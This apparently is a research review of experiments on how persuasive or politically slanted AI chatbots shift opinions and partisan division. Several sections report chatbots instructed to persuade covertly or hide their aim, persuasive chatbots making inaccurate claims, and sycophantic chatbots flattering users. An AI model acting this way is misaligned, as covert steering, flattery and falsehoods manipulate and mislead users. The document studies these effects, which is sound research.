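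Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. But people who talk to a highly persuasive chatbot may come away with more false beliefs as well as a different opinion.

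### Opponents move further than supporters

Participants who disagreed with the chatbot's position beforehand moved 15.2 points towards it, compared with an average of 9.4 for all participants. If these opponents made up half the sample, the other half must have moved 3.6 points, and the gap between the two halves would have shrunk by 11.6 points. This fits the earlier two-group formula, in which those who start further from a source move more.

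Part of the difference arises because someone who already rates a statement at 95 can rise only 5 points. The comparison is also between people who disagreed and people who agreed, and these groups may not belong to different parties. The main results give no figures by party, so we can't calculate from them how the gap between parties changed. The results do suggest that the gap would narrow on issues where opinion closely follows party.

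Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). About a third of the effect remained a month later.

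These chatbots also moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Her own supporters moved less in her favour, so the two camps' preferences ended up closer together. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot likewise moved Harris voters towards Trump. On average, neither camp showed a backlash against the opposing chatbot.

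The effects were larger in the same team's experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and larger still, reaching double digits, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, which would have made them easier to persuade. Vargiu and Nai also note that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to keep to the facts.

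### Against advertisements and expert persuaders

An average shift of several points is large for political campaigning, but comparisons between studies can mislead because their participants and methods differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) therefore tested chatbots and a campaign video in the same experiment. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. A 30-to-60-second video in favour raised the share of people who supported this by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 points.

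When the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The video figure is weaker evidence because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers estimated its effect by adjusting a result from an earlier experiment. The chatbots also had more time to argue, with the user reading about 600 words over seven turns in a typical conversation.

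In a second experiment, with 6,157 people, Chen and colleagues assigned each participant a chatbot that argued against the view they already held. If such chatbots persuade people on both sides, the two sides move closer together. But arguing against every user is the opposite of accommodating their views, and a shared assistant with a single lean wouldn't do it either, because some users would already agree with it. The experiment included no conversations of that kind.

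Chatbots can also persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, while ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7 and the AI systems about 13. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to charity.

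The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write and how fast. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while an AI reply averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Ordinary assistants don't have these limits, so a slanted one can put many one-sided facts into a single answer. But using more facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that instructing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to use them reduced its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

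AI was especially good at persuading opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. An AI system that argues the same side to everyone may therefore bring opposing groups closer together than a human advocate would, although these groups are again defined by initial opinion, not party.

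### Closer to a lean

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a slant closer to one an ordinary chatbot might have. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to take a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. The participants, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, used it to learn about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the Lacey Act, a law from 1900. About 81% of first messages asked what the topic was, and about 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion.

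Fisher and colleagues report results separately for each party, so we can calculate how the gap between the parties changed. The table shows how far each slanted chatbot moved people compared with the neutral one. Positive numbers mean movement to the right. The last column subtracts the Democrats' movement from the Republicans', so a positive number there means the gap widened, if Republicans started to the right of Democrats.

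| Topic | Chatbot | Democrats | Republicans | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually backed by conservatives | Liberal | −0.85 | −0.79 | +0.06 |
| Usually backed by conservatives | Conservative | +0.98 | +0.19 | −0.79 |
| Usually backed by liberals | Liberal | +0.01 | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| Usually backed by liberals | Conservative | +1.44 | +1.42 | −0.02 |

The units are log-odds, so a value of −0.85 means that the odds of a more liberal shift were about 2.3 times as high as with the neutral chatbot. Each party's estimate comes from a separate model, so subtracting one estimate from the other gives only an approximate difference.

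On liberal topics, the conservative chatbot moved both parties strongly to the right and left the gap between them almost unchanged. The liberal chatbot did much the same in the other direction on conservative topics. The gap changed sizeably in only one case, narrowing when the conservative chatbot moved Democrats but hardly moved Republicans. Fisher and colleagues think these Republicans already agreed with it too strongly to move much further. Neither party moved detectably away from either chatbot's position.

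However, each combination of party and chatbot had only about 50 people, so each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 1. The apparent narrowing could be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a widening of similar size. The experiment shows that a slanted chatbot can persuade people in both parties, but it is too small to show that the gap stays the same.

The same participants divided a city's budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, then revised their plans after feedback from the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut the combined share for education and welfare by 8.4 percentage points, while Republicans who used the liberal one raised it by the same amount. About half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion in this task, so they may have treated it more like an adviser than a search engine.

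Both tasks used chatbots with an added slant. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also tested models with only their existing lean. An early version reported that people who discussed an issue with a chatbot became up to five percentage points more likely to share its preference. The August 2026 version, which reports a new experiment with 1,523 Americans, found that the effect came from instructions to argue a side.

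Participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers picked models whose answers to survey questions had been the most liberal or the most conservative. They told some models to argue for the side they leaned toward and others only to stay on topic. After three minutes of conversation, participants said whether they supported the proposal. Models told only to stay on topic had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points), and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Telling models to argue a side increased the effect by 10.6 points.

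This is the best evidence that the large effect of a chatbot told to argue for one side does not extend to an assistant that merely leans towards one. But a model that picks the liberal answer in a survey may still describe both sides when a user asks about the issue. The lack of an effect might therefore mean that the lean hardly appeared in the conversations, not that people resisted it.

Aldahoul and colleagues also found that, across all the chatbots, people moved 6.1 percentage points less when a chatbot argued against their own party's side. If that is right, a shared chatbot would widen the gap between the parties, because it would be more persuasive to the party whose side it took. The paper shows each party's answers only in a chart, so the exact change can't be calculated. The researchers had not predicted the 6.1-point difference, an earlier pilot had pointed the other way, and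 the difference was not statistically significant when they analysed the two kinds of chatbot separately.

It also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' finding that opponents moved more. The studies measured opinion differently, which may explain part of the conflict. A firm opponent who moves from 10 to 25 on a 100-point scale would show no change if asked only to choose between "support" and "oppose". But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the AI systems in the contest with debaters got many opponents to change sides.

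*AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes a study in which 1,912 people read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968, either in summaries by GPT-4o or in Wikipedia entries. Nobody had told GPT-4o to persuade, and its default summaries were accurate, but they left readers with slightly more liberal opinions of the events than Wikipedia did. Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, described the difference as one between a moderate stance and a somewhat liberal one.

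Few people have firm opinions about a strike in 1919, which may be why a slight difference in framing could influence readers' views of it, while the unsteered models had no effect on views about gun control. Another possible explanation is that a small shift can show up on a graded scale but not in a choice between support and opposition. The study measured opinions of the two events, so it doesn't show that readers changed their views on current policy.

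The Yale researchers also asked GPT-4o for deliberately slanted summaries. Those with a liberal slant moved readers to the left whatever their politics, while those with a conservative slant had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. The liberal summaries would leave the gap between liberals and conservatives unchanged if everyone moved equally far, and the conservative summaries would widen it if other readers did not move at all. Yale's account includes no effect sizes by group, so we can't check either condition. It also has no information on whether the default summaries affected liberals and conservatives differently.

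### Disclosing persuasive intent

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure makes people harder to persuade. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

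The chatbot shifted people's opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with the AI label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions. The AI label probably made no difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, including at least 98% of those who saw no label. But people learned of the chatbot's intent from the instructions. Those who saw them argued back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not become detectably angrier.

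The researchers found no evidence that the effect of disclosure depended on whether people had supported the policy beforehand. If disclosure halves the influence on both sides, it also halves any narrowing of the gap between them. In the earlier two-group example, the gap would fall from 0.80 to 0.76 instead of 0.72. Disclosure would partly protect people from persuasion but could leave opposing groups further apart than they would be without it.

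A slanted chatbot can change people's opinions even when they know its aim. The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and their opinions still shifted. In Fisher and colleagues' study, the opinions of people who recognised the chatbot's slant shifted as much as those of people who did not, although the researchers had not randomly assigned who noticed.

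This kind of disclosure suits a campaign's chatbot, whose instructions can be revealed. A lean that comes from training may not be intended to persuade anyone. A company could still warn users that its model is politically biased, but that is a different message and may have a different effect.

### From the laboratory to everyday use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven, so many seem to have found the conversations interesting. They might never have started one without the payment, though. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had already been persuasive, so their 13-point effect is larger than a typical issue would give.

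Participants also heard only one side, and most studies measured opinion within minutes. Vargiu and Nai point out that in real campaigns people meet many competing messages and can choose which sources to ignore. A conversation usually covers one issue, but the parties disagree about many. If a chatbot narrows the gap between them by 5 points on one issue out of ten and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average gap narrows by half a point.

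Some of these limits could make the experiments understate an assistant's influence. People go back to the same assistant for years, and Karell suggests that small effects could build up. The effects could also fade between conversations, or level off once a user has heard the assistant's main arguments. Single-session experiments can't show which of these happens. The effects are much smaller when people use an assistant in their ordinary lives for several weeks.

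## Experiments that measure division after talking to a chatbot

A smaller group of experiments measures division directly, as the distance between people's positions or their feelings about the other side. In most of them, the chatbot argues against each person's view or agrees with it, whatever that view is. An assistant that takes a side would instead agree with some users and disagree with the rest.

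### Pulling both sides towards the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how much their country should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). He excluded anyone who chose 4, the current level of support. The others had six minutes to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half of them talked to a version that argued for 4, using different arguments for people who wanted less support and people who wanted more. The control group talked to what Walter calls a neutral chatbot, though it was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing view.

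Walter chose three measures of polarisation in advance. The first is each person's distance from 4, so someone at 2 and someone at 6 both score 2. The second is the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative. The third compares how the two groups' answers were spread across the scale after the conversation.

All three measures showed less polarisation among people who had talked to the persuading chatbot. Their distance from the middle fell by 0.39 points more than the control group's. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points, while in the control group it went from 1.80 to 1.84. Most people gave the same answer as before, and about a third moved closer to the middle.

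The average distance from the middle and the gap between liberals and conservatives are different measures. If every liberal had wanted more support for Ukraine and every conservative less, moving each of them 0.39 points towards the middle would have narrowed the gap by 0.78 points. It narrowed by only 0.32 relative to the control group, partly because some people disagreed with their own side about Ukraine. A liberal who goes from 2 to 3 moves towards the middle but widens the gap, because this raises the liberal average, which was already above the conservative one.

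A month later, Walter asked the same question in a survey disguised as an unrelated study, which made participants less likely to give the answer they thought he wanted. About 70% of them responded, and the effect was still statistically significant. Participants' feelings changed less than their opinions did. They said they understood their opponents better but did not feel warmer towards them.

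Walter's chatbot argued for the same position with everyone, so in a sense it leaned towards the status quo. But that position lay between the two groups, and by the earlier formula a source in between narrows the gap whenever it draws both sides towards it. The experiment doesn't test an assistant that is more extreme than one of the groups.

In a second experiment, Walter asked 838 people whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some talked to GPT-4o, some to a person from the other side who would earn $1 for moving them towards the middle, and some read a list of the same arguments. Average distance from the middle fell by 0.14 points with the AI, 0.10 with the human persuaders and 0.24 with the text. These differences were not statistically significant, and the human persuaders' effect was indistinguishable from zero. A conversation may therefore add little to the effect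 of reading good arguments.

This experiment had no untreated group, and people selected for holding views away from the middle tend to give slightly more moderate answers when asked again, so some of the change may not be due to persuasion. People who talked to the AI became a little more likely to say that their opponents shared their moral values. But when Walter let participants split a dollar with someone from the other side, all three groups gave away 20 to 25 cents on average.

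### Tone and party

A chatbot that argues with people can make their opinions less extreme and still leave them colder towards their opponents. Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 American adults in early 2025, reported in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. Participants gave their positions on Ukraine, gun regulation, energy and the federal budget, and a chatbot then argued against their most extreme one. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

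Both versions made people's positions less extreme than those of the control group, who chatted about firefighters, by 0.28 SD for the blunt chatbot and 0.27 SD for the attentive one. The chatbot's style did affect how people felt about their opponents. On a feeling thermometer for people who disagreed with them about the issue, users of the attentive chatbot were 0.23 SD warmer than the control group and 0.55 SD warmer than users of the blunt one. This implies that the blunt chatbot left people about 0.3 SD colder than the control group. When participants rated their opponents on traits such as selfishness and intelligence, however, users of the blunt chatbot and the control group gave similar ratings. Hruschka and Appel measured all of this straight after the conversation, so the effects may not have lasted.

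*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) studied 527 Americans, most of whom argued with GPT-5.1. The study compared debates, in which the chatbot tried to win, with discussions, in which it looked for common ground. The researchers told some people to argue for their real view and others to argue against it. The chatbot always took the opposite side, so people who argued against their own view heard the chatbot defend it.

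People moved 0.20 SD further towards the other side when the chatbot opposed their real view than when it defended it. Their preference for people who agreed with them also fell by an extra 0.21 SD. Debate and discussion worked equally well for people arguing their real view, but those arguing against their real view came to feel more positively about opponents in a discussion than in a debate.

This seems to conflict with the coldness that Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot caused. But Zhu and colleagues presented the exercise as a role-playing game, and their chatbot ended by commenting on the merits of what the person had said, which may have made the debate feel less hostile. The improvement in feelings did not carry over to a second session two weeks later, when participants rated their opponents on a different issue.

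In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and wrote down their position on it. Unlike the earlier chatbots, which didn't claim to belong to a party, the chatbot in this study then presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and either agreed or disagreed with the user. The table compares the other three combinations of party and agreement with a chatbot from the user's own party that agreed. Affective and perceived polarisation are on 100-point scales, and trust is on the survey's own scale.

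| Chatbot | Affective polarisation | Perceived polarisation | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 | −0.45 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 | −0.50 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.9 | −0.26 |

A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the user reduced division most, mainly because people became warmer towards that party. A chatbot from the user's own party that disagreed reduced it less, by making people cooler towards their own side. Feelings also improved when a chatbot from the other party disagreed with the user, but this result is less certain because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

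The two combinations that reduced division most reliably also lowered trust in AI the most. People found all three combinations less satisfying than agreement from their own party. Their positions on the issue did not detectably change, and a month later the differences in affective polarisation between the groups were no longer detectable.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a similar change in feelings. After a chatbot conversation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell from 53.4 to 47.2 degrees among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans, again mostly because they warmed to the other party. Agreement that seems to come from an opponent can therefore reduce hostility. Most assistants declare no party, so people would not be surprised in the same way when an assistant agreed with them.

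### When the chatbot agrees

If disagreement from a chatbot softens people's opinions, agreement might harden them. Chatbots often agree with users too readily or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested its effects in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The first experiment was about gun control and used GPT-4o. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5. Some people talked to a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, others to one instructed to question it, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

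The flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less so. The third experiment separated facts from validation and found that one-sided facts caused this effect, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that mostly gives facts favouring one side could therefore harden the opinions of people already on that side, even if it never flatters anyone.

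An AI's agreement has had similar effects in personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than people whose AI challenged them. This comparison doesn't show how they would have felt without any AI.

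Ordinary chatbots seem to harden opinions much less than deliberately flattering ones. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found standard models had no effect on political attitudes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, ordinary AI advice brought people closer together, even though it flattered them.

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, ranging from investing money to judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

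One reason may be that even a flattering chatbot brings up points the user hadn't considered. At that ratio, about 38% of its arguments still went against the user's leaning, and the gap narrowed more when that share was higher. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. When they instructed the AI to flatter users more, the gap narrowed less, but it was not detectably wider than without AI.

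These results are compatible with those of Rathje and colleagues if a chatbot makes people more extreme only when it withholds most opposing arguments. Part of the difference may come from the topics, since few of the 30 tasks were as divisive as abortion or gun control. Conlon and Schwardmann also grouped people by their initial leaning rather than by party.

In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people chose flattering chatbots over disagreeable ones, and they considered the flattering ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like a chatbot that mostly agrees with them but still tells them something new. Either way, outside an experiment, people would be most likely to abandon the chatbots that argue hardest against them.

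### One lean for everyone

On policy opinions, disagreement from a chatbot tends to narrow gaps, while strong, one-sided agreement can widen them. An assistant that leans the same way for everyone disagrees with one side and agrees with the other, so it can do both at once. Suppose that, on the earlier immigration scale, disagreement moves people 0.3 points towards the other side and agreement moves people 0.1 points further from it. The gap would then narrow by 0.2 points.

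| Chatbot | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Disagrees with everyone | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Agrees with everyone | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Favours more immigration | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The leaning chatbot narrows the gap here, but much less than a chatbot that disagrees with everyone does. The gap would stay the same if agreement and disagreement moved people equally far, and would widen only if agreement moved them further.

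In Walter's first experiment, the validating chatbot moved liberals 0.06 points towards more support for Ukraine, and the persuading chatbot moved conservatives 0.11 points in the same direction. If a single pro-Ukraine chatbot had both effects, the gap between liberals and conservatives would narrow by 0.05 points. By the same calculation, a chatbot that favoured less support would narrow the gap by 0.19 points. These estimates are very uncertain, and they are based on chatbots that responded to each person's opinion and never argued for one end of the scale.

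Other evidence suggests that chatbots usually change people's opinions more when they disagree with them than when they agree. Extra flattery did not push people apart in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and in the large British persuasion experiments, opponents of the chatbot's position moved much further than supporters. The main contrary evidence is Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that people moved less when a chatbot argued against their own party's side. On balance, a shared lean seems more likely to narrow the gap in opinions slightly than to widen it.

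The effect on feelings is harder to predict. Users who disagree with the assistant may think it biased, while those who agree with it see nothing wrong. The closest test is an experiment by Kim and colleagues. If an assistant presented itself as a Democrat and took Democratic positions, Democrats would hear agreement from their own party and Republicans would hear disagreement from the other. Those combinations reduced hostility less than the two that people didn't expect, disagreement from their own party and agreement from the other. But the experiment had no group without a political conversation, so we can't tell from it whether such an assistant would leave the parties more hostile than having no assistant would.

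The uninstructed chatbot in the first two experiments by Rathje and colleagues, which gave people its ordinary answers, is the closest condition to an assistant without a party label. Its lack of effect is weaker evidence than it seems if the measure is extremity, because average extremity can stay the same while everyone moves in the same direction. This would happen if the chatbot moved supporters of gun control 0.2 points away from the middle and equally many opponents 0.2 points towards it. Only separate results for each side, such as those Fisher and colleagues gave for a small sample, would show the shift.

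A real assistant may also adjust its answers to suit its users' views, which audits such as *AI Pandering* try to measure. In the earlier example, this adjustment made the gap between the two groups narrow less.

These experiments also provide little evidence about people in the middle. Walter excluded them, although the midpoint was the most common answer, and Hruschka and Appel had the chatbot argue against each person's most extreme view. An assistant with a political lean would also talk to moderates. If it moved moderate Democrats to the left but did not move moderate Republicans, the parties would grow further apart even if people with firmer views did not change their minds.

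## What a persuasive assistant does in weeks of ordinary use

People who use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets may go weeks without mentioning politics, which gives a slanted assistant few chances to influence them. But they keep returning to the same assistant, and may trust it more than they would an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much an assistant persuades people under these conditions.

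### Covert argument and open argument

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search and a voice mode like those of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants used it for about a month for everyday tasks, such as planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

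A control group of 1,106 people used an unmodified assistant. Another 1,422 used an assistant that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other 632 used the unmodified assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, as in a typical survey experiment.

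Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views about it, and politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas. It also fits into conversations about jobs, money and the effects of AI.

The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for, compared with people who had not heard the argument. The ranges in brackets are 95% margins of error.

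| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for or against $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

One open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect was barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for movement in one direction. They also asked one question about universal basic income every week, and found no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign that the effect grew. This is evidence against the idea that small amounts of persuasion from a familiar assistant add up, at least over two months.

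The comparison favours the open conversation somewhat, because participants answered the questions straight after it, while many had last heard the covert argument days or weeks before. In the British persuasion experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.14 SD after a month, still four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey a month later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

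An earlier test on the same platform shows that the assistant could persuade people when they discussed the subject on which it took a side. Researchers paid participants to talk to it about social media. It argued to some that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

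### Few openings and brief mentions

The assistant never mentioned UBI to four in ten people in the covert group. After five weeks, it had mentioned UBI to only a third of them. The researchers then put an economics news story and suggestions for economic topics on everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without those changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

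UBI came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The average participant had about 65 conversations, so the assistant mentioned UBI to them about twice in eight weeks. The assistant sometimes hedged, particularly when arguing against UBI, by acknowledging its benefits first.

The effect was small even among people who heard the argument. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the assignment changed opinions only among people who heard the argument because of it, the effect on them was the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

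Hearing the argument more often did not seem to persuade people more either. The researchers used participants' conversations from before the experiment to predict how often each person would give the assistant an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

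The most likely explanation is that the assistant said so little about UBI. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Chatbots in the earlier experiments persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, and an aside in a conversation about something else leaves little room for them.

The effect of these conversations may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who raised a relevant subject in the 24 hours before it, the covert effect was 0.10 SD, compared with 0.06 SD among those who did so in the week before. But participants chose when to raise these subjects, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

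### How often conversations are political

Estimates of how much ordinary use is political depend on what counts as politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) applies a broad definition, which includes public policy and social issues, to 250,000 Claude conversations from one week in September. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* counts only conversations whose main subject was politics. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers a year of ChatGPT conversations that a panel of American users agreed to share. Zu's *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies 4.3 million conversations from public collections, which include several companies' assistants and users around the world.

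| Source | Assistant and period | What counts | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | ChatGPT, July 2025 to June 2026 | Politics, government or law | 7.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude, September 2026 | Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Zu | Several, 2023 to 2025 | Politics, including dealings with public agencies | 3.9% |
| Velez and colleagues | Their own, August and September 2026 | The 2026 midterms | 0.7% |
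| Anthropic | Claude, September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Free Systems | Claude, April and May 2026 | Politics as the main subject | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude, September 2026 | Requests for a voting recommendation | About 0.01% |

Many of the conversations that the broad definitions count as political give an assistant little chance to take a side. In the Rutgers data, 53% of political conversations were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% (about 3.4% of all conversations) were about society at large. Zu also found that people asked for information or help with documents far more often than they stated an opinion. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation.

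Individual issues come up even less often. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%. At 65 conversations per person over eight weeks, at most about one user in five would have discussed immigration. An assistant with a general left-wing or right-wing lean would have more opportunities to persuade, because it could tilt its answers on every political subject, but those answers would be spread over many issues.

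Although only a small share of conversations were political, nearly half of the people in the Rutgers panel had at least one. Users rarely challenged the answers they got. They asked ChatGPT to back up what it had told them in only 0.22% of political conversations and cited a source of their own in 0.36%, though some may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it.

Political use also rises around elections. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American Claude conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at just over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 vote, but that figure includes businesses' use of its models, so it can't be used to measure how much consumer use has grown.

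Anthropic found that most people who used Claude during the midterms wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests. The largest effect in the earlier candidate and ballot experiments was also on a ballot measure, a Massachusetts proposal on psychedelic drugs. A slanted assistant may therefore have the most influence in low-profile votes, where people have weak opinions and ask for its help. Many of those votes don't divide the parties, so the influence would affect the result more than polarisation.

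Zu compared conversations with assistants in the United States just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. The share about politics did not rise substantially, but the political conversations became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme. Conversations outside the United States showed no similar change. In such periods, an assistant that accommodates its users would have more strong views and emotions to respond to.

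### What users noticed

Covert persuasion made people like the assistant slightly less. Compared with the control group, users of the covertly persuasive assistant rated it 0.12 SD more biased and 0.13 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend. Their trust in it did not detectably fall, and they sent about as many messages as other participants. But the researchers were paying them to use it, so the experiment can't show how many would have stopped using it without payment.

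People noticed open persuasion far more than covert persuasion. They rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.28 SD more biased than one that discussed an unrelated topic, and 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them. Open argument was about ten times as persuasive as covert argument and seemed about ten times as biased. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder to have much influence, and that either would make its efforts easier to detect.

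An assistant that only leans to one side doesn't face quite the same trade-off. It can wait for users to ask about politics instead of steering conversations there. It then gives a full answer rather than a brief aside, and users may not find this odd.

### What the experiment can't show about polarisation

The assistant argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of UBI towards each other, as chatbots did in several of the experiments on division. Under covert persuasion, opponents moved 0.057 SD towards UBI and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it, which would narrow the gap between them by about 0.08 SD. In the open conversation, opponents moved 0.22 SD and supporters 0.42 SD in the same directions, which would narrow the gap by 0.64 SD. Velez and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the data, and the covert figures are too small to distinguish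 reliably from each other or from zero.

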